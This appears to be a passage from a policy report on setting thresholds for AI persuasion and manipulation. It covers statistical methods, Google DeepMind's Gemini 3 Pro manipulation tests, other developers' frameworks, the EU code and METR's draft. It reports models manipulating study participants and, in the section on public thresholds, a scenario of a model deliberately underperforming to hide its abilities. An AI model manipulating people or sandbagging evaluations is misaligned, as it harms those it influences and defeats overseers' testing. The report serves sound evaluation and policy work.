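Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the effect is below the threshold, which many people wrongly think a p-value gives. The researcher starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for how large the effect might be before the study, then uses the data to update these probabilities. The updated set is called the posterior.

Researchers call the range of effects too small to matter the region of practical equivalence. For a persuasive model, it contains every effect below the bound. A developer might claim that its model's effect is below the bound if the posterior probability that the effect is inside this region is at least 95%. Researchers also use the region with confidence intervals. The textbook chapter *Equivalence testing* gives an example in which the estimate is inside the region but part of its confidence interval is outside, so the question remains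 undecided.

With plenty of data, the Bayesian and ordinary methods usually agree. In the study of 4,000 people, a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all effects as equally likely gives a 99% probability that the effect is below 3 points. The result can depend on the prior when there is little data. The table shows an invented study with 200 people per group, which found an effect of 2 points with a standard error of 2.5.

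| What the researcher assumes beforehand | Probability that the effect is below 3 points |
|---|---|
| All effects are equally likely | 66% |
| The effect is probably close to that of earlier models (9 points, standard deviation 3) | 17% |
| The effect is probably close to zero (standard deviation 1) | 99.8% |

This study would be inconclusive under an ordinary equivalence test, but a developer that assumed in advance that its model was harmless could use the same data to claim near certainty that the effect is below the threshold.

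The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), addresses this risk by asking companies to justify the prior and set the criteria for success before the trial begins. It says that companies generally use simulations to check how often their method would reach the right conclusion. For studies of this size, such a check would show that an analysis using the optimistic prior has a 99.9% chance of clearing a model whose true effect is exactly 3 points, compared with 5% for the ordinary test.

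The Bayesian method is still attractive when there is good earlier evidence. A developer testing a slightly modified version of a well-studied model could use the earlier results to recruit fewer people. But the prior should come from measured effects of comparable models, and the developer should show whether a more sceptical prior would change the conclusion.

### When reach and persistence are uncertain

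A larger persuasion study doesn't reduce the uncertainty about reach, so the bound has to allow for it separately.

Suppose a regulator wants to limit the change in an election margin to 1 point, a third of the effect lasts, and the model always argues for the same side. The model is equally likely to reach 10% or 50% of voters. The largest acceptable effect would be 15 points at 10% reach and 3 points at 50%. Averaging these to get a bound of 9 points would allow an average change well over the regulator's limit, because a model with a 9-point effect would change the margin by 0.6 points at the lower reach and 3 points at the higher one, or 1.8 on average.

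An average reach of 30% gives a bound of 5 points, which keeps the average change to 1 point but allows a change of 1.7 points if the model reaches half of voters. A reach of half gives a bound of 3 points, which always keeps the change within the limit. Using the average is reasonable if the regulator is willing to balance bad outcomes against good ones. If it wants to stay within the limit in almost every election, it should use a reach near the top of the plausible range.

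Being cautious about every input at once can make the bound stricter than anyone intended. In another invented example, the best estimate of reach is 10%, with only a 5% chance that it exceeds 30%. The best estimate of persistence is 20%, with only a 5% chance that it exceeds 40%. The bound for a 1-point change in margin depends on how the regulator combines them:

- The best estimates give a bound of 25 points, with no allowance for uncertainty.
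- Using 30% and 40% together gives 4.2 points, although both inputs are unlikely to be that high at once.
- Treating the two uncertainties as independent and combining them gives about 6.8 points, if each input is as likely to be twice its best estimate as half of it, and so on.

Drug regulators face a similar choice. The FDA's usual method uses the cautious end of the confidence interval from both the earlier trials and the new one. An alternative, the synthesis method, combines the uncertainty from both into a single interval, so a drug can pass more easily. The FDA prefers the stricter method for deciding whether a drug works at all, and accepts the other for judging whether it keeps enough of the existing drug's benefit. By the same reasoning, a regulator could use the stricter method for the most serious harms. The FDA also advises against automatically halving an estimate to be safe,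 and asks that any reduction be justified by specific reasons based on the available data.

A bound also goes out of date when the facts behind it change. As care for heart attacks improved, fewer patients died even without clot-dissolving drugs, so a margin based on streptokinase's old absolute benefit would have become too lenient. The FDA switched to a margin based on relative risk, which had been more stable. For persuasion, reach is most likely to change. A developer that clears a model at 10% reach with a bound of 15 points should commit to testing it again as its audience grows, because at 50% reach the bound would be 3 points.

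## What thresholds do developers and regulators use now?

Google DeepMind defines its threshold for harmful manipulation in words and has not published the numbers it uses to judge whether a model is getting close. When it tested Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, the model changed people's beliefs more than written arguments did, but the company judged the results to be well below its warning level. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the main risks of advanced AI but leaves developers to decide how much is acceptable.

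### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company announced a level for harmful manipulation with the framework's third version in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and still labels it exploratory in version 3.1, from April 2026. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if additional harm "at severe scale" could reasonably follow.

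Google DeepMind doesn't define "systematically" or "substantially" with figures. "Systematically" presumably means that the model changes minds reliably, and "substantially" that it changes them by a lot. If so, a small effect on many people could fall outside the level even if the resulting harm were severe. In an earlier worked example, a 2-point vote-switch effect was enough to decide a close election when an assistant reached 40% of voters. The company would have to judge whether 2 points per person is "substantial".

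"Severe scale" has no figure either, whether in votes, money or lives. For some other risks, such as biological weapons, Google DeepMind has added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation.

The framework is clearer about the baseline. A footnote defines additional harm as harm compared with a world without generative AI, so the baseline stays fixed as models improve.

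However, once a model has reached the level, Google DeepMind uses a second baseline, which is what other companies' public models can do. It considers this when deciding whether its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough for release. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. Several companies could each justify releasing a manipulative model by citing the others' models.

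Google DeepMind also considers the scope of deployment at this second stage. A small private release may pose much less risk than a public one, so it can accept a more capable model for a few trusted users. But if it judges a model to be below the level, it considers the model acceptable for release without separately calculating how many people will use it. The number of users can still influence the first judgement, because severe harm usually requires many users, but the framework doesn't specify how many to assume.

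Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to give itself time to prepare if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. These thresholds can be based on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model crosses one, the company looks more closely at the risk. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if a test turns out to be too easy, but drug regulators allow companies less freedom, requiring them to fix the margin before the trial.

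### The Gemini 3 Pro test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the United Kingdom. Some talked with a model that was instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers also measured whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. They reported the differences between groups as odds ratios.

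On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had significantly more influence than the flashcards. The two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. It published a chart of the odds ratios, but no threshold to compare them with. For cyberattacks, it did report that solving 11 of 12 hard challenges put the model above the alert threshold.

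The Gemini test compares conversation with flashcards, so it measures what conversation adds to static text. Flashcards are a demanding baseline because written arguments can have much of the effect of a conversation, as the British experiments on policy issues showed. The baseline is a suitable stand-in for a world without generative AI if people would otherwise have read something similar, but the test understates the AI's effect on people who would have read nothing about the issue.

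The experiment had only 421 people in the AI group and 189 in the flashcard group, which limits what it can rule out. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 attitude points, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3.6 points above the estimate. If the AI had done no better than the flashcards, the study could have ruled out an advantage of 3.6 points or more. But an estimated advantage must be at least 4.3 points to be statistically significant, which puts the upper limit at about 8 points or higher. A significant result for attitude points therefore could not have shown that the AI's advantage was below, say, 5 points.

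The estimate may be even less precise. Google DeepMind reports groups of 421 and 189 people "for each model", but together these make up all 610 participants. The 421 people were therefore probably divided between the two Gemini models, with the other 189 as a shared control group. If the split was even, which the report doesn't specify, each model talked with about 210 people, and the upper limit is 4.1 points above the estimate instead of 3.6.

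An even split would also make the comparison between the two models weak. On the same assumptions, the smallest difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting was 6.8 points. In the British experiments, GPT-3.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were 3.3 points apart, and a study like this would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting that difference. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions could make the estimates considerably more precise. Even so, the lack of a significant difference is not good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is no more persuasive than its predecessor.

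Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help someone reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. The company also had outside testers send Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Overtly harmful responses were rare, but this kind of test doesn't measure how responses affect people.

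Later models may not go through a new experiment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduces the next model in the series, released in February. Under the company's rules, a later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Google DeepMind judges this by factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Persuasiveness can change without much change in either. The two versions of GPT-4o in the British experiments were probably about the same size, and one was 3.5 points more persuasive than the other.

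### Odds ratios from nine experiments

The March 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues gives the detailed results that the Gemini 3 Pro report lacks. Its nine experiments involved 3,590 people in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. On public policy, participants answered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. On finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and on health they chose between two fictitious supplements. They then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read flashcards, before answering again.

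The table shows the percentage of people who changed sides among those who started on the opposite side from the AI or the flashcards. The AI in these results had explicit instructions to manipulate. The last column covers decisions such as donating or investing part of a bonus. The percentages come from the paper's counts and odds ratios, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Subject | Changed sides after flashcards | Changed sides after AI | Odds ratio for changing sides | Odds ratio for committing money |
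|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The odds ratio for health is low partly because the health flashcards changed more minds than the ones on policy or finance. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. If these cards had been only as persuasive as the policy cards, the same 55% would have given an odds ratio of 2.7. A developer with a limit of 2 could therefore make the same model pass or fail by rewriting the flashcards.

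The AI was almost as effective when it had a position to promote but no instruction to manipulate. The odds ratio for changing sides was 1.83 on policy and 3.05 on finance. Only 8.8% of its responses on policy contained a manipulative technique, compared with 30.3% when it had instructions to use them. On health, it was no better than the flashcards at getting people to change sides, and worse at strengthening their existing preferences.

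These measures are also poor at detecting small shifts. Someone who already leans the AI's way counts as having a stronger belief only if they move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a person who starts at 60 has to reach 80. If an AI moved everyone from 60 to 63, the average attitude would rise by 3 points, but this measure would record no effect. A limit on such an odds ratio therefore can't replace a limit in attitude points.

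In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India changed their beliefs or acted at significantly different rates from people in Britain or the United States. These comparisons combine the AI and flashcard groups, so the differences may partly reflect that some populations change their minds or donate more readily whatever they read. They are still a reason not to rely only on a British sample, which is all the Gemini 3 Pro test used.

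In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes this work for Google DeepMind as the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring AI manipulation in the real world, but cautions that behaviour in the experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Akbulut and colleagues set no limit for any of their measures. They tested the same model that Google DeepMind had already cleared for release, so the company may well consider odds ratios of 2 or 3 acceptable, but it hasn't said so.

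### Companies that leave persuasion out

OpenAI used to have a persuasion threshold. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion as low, medium, high or critical. A model was "medium" if its content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, "high" if it was as persuasive as someone who can bring about national change, such as a skilled politician, and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could release models rated medium, but not those still rated high after safeguards. In 2024, it judged that GPT-4o had just crossed into medium. The "high" level would have been hard to test. The AI that beat elite debaters in the 2026 experiments would clearly have been at least medium, but we can't tell from that result whether it was as persuasive as a politician with a national following.

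OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said the framework covered severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for models and users, which restrict political manipulation and campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

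This definition of harm largely excludes political persuasion, because an AI could change who wins a national election without killing anyone or causing measurable economic damage. Google DeepMind's "severe scale" is vaguer but could include political harm. The advantage of OpenAI relying on rules is that a ban on political manipulation applies however small the effect is. But a ban doesn't help anyone decide whether an assistant that still leans slightly towards one party after training is safe enough to release.

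Anthropic also left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for a different reason. The company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky, but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Google DeepMind also considers the science immature, but it adopted a provisional level. xAI tests for harmful manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities to assess under the company's framework, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

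### The EU code and METR's blank space

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers linked to the AI Act, treats harmful manipulation as one of four main systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Its definition covers "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or important decision-makers. The code also mentions conversations over several turns, influence that people can't detect, and damage to democratic processes.

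This definition comes closer than OpenAI's to addressing persuasion at scale, since it refers directly to populations and democracy. But it doesn't specify how many people make a population "large" or how much distortion is too much. It also gives no baseline for "significantly enhancing" the capability to persuade.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how difficult these gaps are to fill. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the document from the perspective of a hypothetical developer to show how a company might follow the EU code. It is not any company's policy, and METR doesn't present it as a recommendation.

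METR suggests measurable limits for most risks. A model would reach the limit for cyberattacks if it succeeded half the time at challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, the limit refers to attacks that could kill more than 100 people. For harmful manipulation, METR says developers should define a measurable limit but leaves the space for it blank. It lists safeguards, such as monitoring for large-scale political propaganda, but doesn't specify how persuasive a model must be before a developer needs them.

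The August 2025 version of the draft has the same gap. In it, METR suggests two studies as examples of how to test for manipulation. Both are about written messages, although the EU definition emphasises conversations. METR also warns that there is no clear way to translate test scores into real-world harm.

That version also allows a developer to do lighter testing on a new model if it is no more capable than a "safe reference model". Models released before 10 July 2025 could qualify as references if the developer knew them well and had no reason to think their risks were unacceptable. OpenAI released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o before that date, and it moved people in Britain by 11.8 points. If it served as the reference for manipulation, a new model with the same effect could get lighter testing, so 11.8 points could become a baseline even though no one had decided it was acceptable.

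None of these documents combines a number for persuasion with a baseline and a measurable outcome for the population.

| Policy or test | Number for persuasion | Baseline | Outcome for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2026 | None public | No generative AI | Harm "at severe scale", with no figure |
| Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | Secret alert threshold | Flashcards | None |
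| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | None | None for persuasion | Deaths, injuries or economic damage, for other risks |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | None | None for persuasion | None for persuasion |
| EU code of practice | None | Unclear | Harm to democracy and fundamental rights, with no figure |
| METR's example, 2025 | Blank | None | Quotes the EU definition |

A threshold can be a numerical limit on the chance of a harmful outcome for society. For example, METR cites a proposal to allow no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. A limit on the chance that an AI changes who wins an election would have the same form.

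### Should the thresholds be public?

Google DeepMind has some good reasons to rely on expert judgement. The odds ratio for changing sides ranged from 1.4 to 3.4 depending on the subject, and part of that range came from the quality of the flashcards, so a single published limit would suggest more precision than the science supports. A company might also be reluctant to correct a wrong public number, because any change would look like an excuse.

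A developer could also game a public limit by choosing prompts, topics and samples that bring its model in just below it. Keeping the limit secret wouldn't prevent this if the developer set the limit itself. Secrecy could help against other people and perhaps against models. METR's draft describes a scenario in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test to hide what it can do, which might be easier if the model had learned the limit. However, Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to run its manipulation experiments, so people can already prepare for the test, and hiding the limit probably adds little protection.

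The case for disclosing thresholds is that outsiders can't otherwise check a developer's conclusions. The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that readers should be able to follow a developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety. For manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, readers can see the odds ratios but have to trust the company that these were not near the threshold.

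Readers also can't tell whether the threshold has moved. It could have, because Google DeepMind has already changed how it judges another risk. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After the company revised its framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not. Google DeepMind says the revised approach reflects real-world harm more accurately, and that it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. That may be right, but readers can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the threshold. Revisions can also attract little attention. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update was the only version the company published without a press release.

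The science is still immature, which is a better reason to call a limit provisional than to hide it. Other researchers can't point out that a limit depends on the flashcards, or that it misses small shifts, unless they know what it is.

A company that still worries about gaming could give its threshold to a regulator before the test and publish it afterwards. The regulator could check that the company hadn't changed the threshold after seeing the results. Developers that follow the code could include the threshold in the reports on their models that they already send to the EU's AI Office. If a company never published its threshold, voters couldn't know how much risk to their elections it had accepted.
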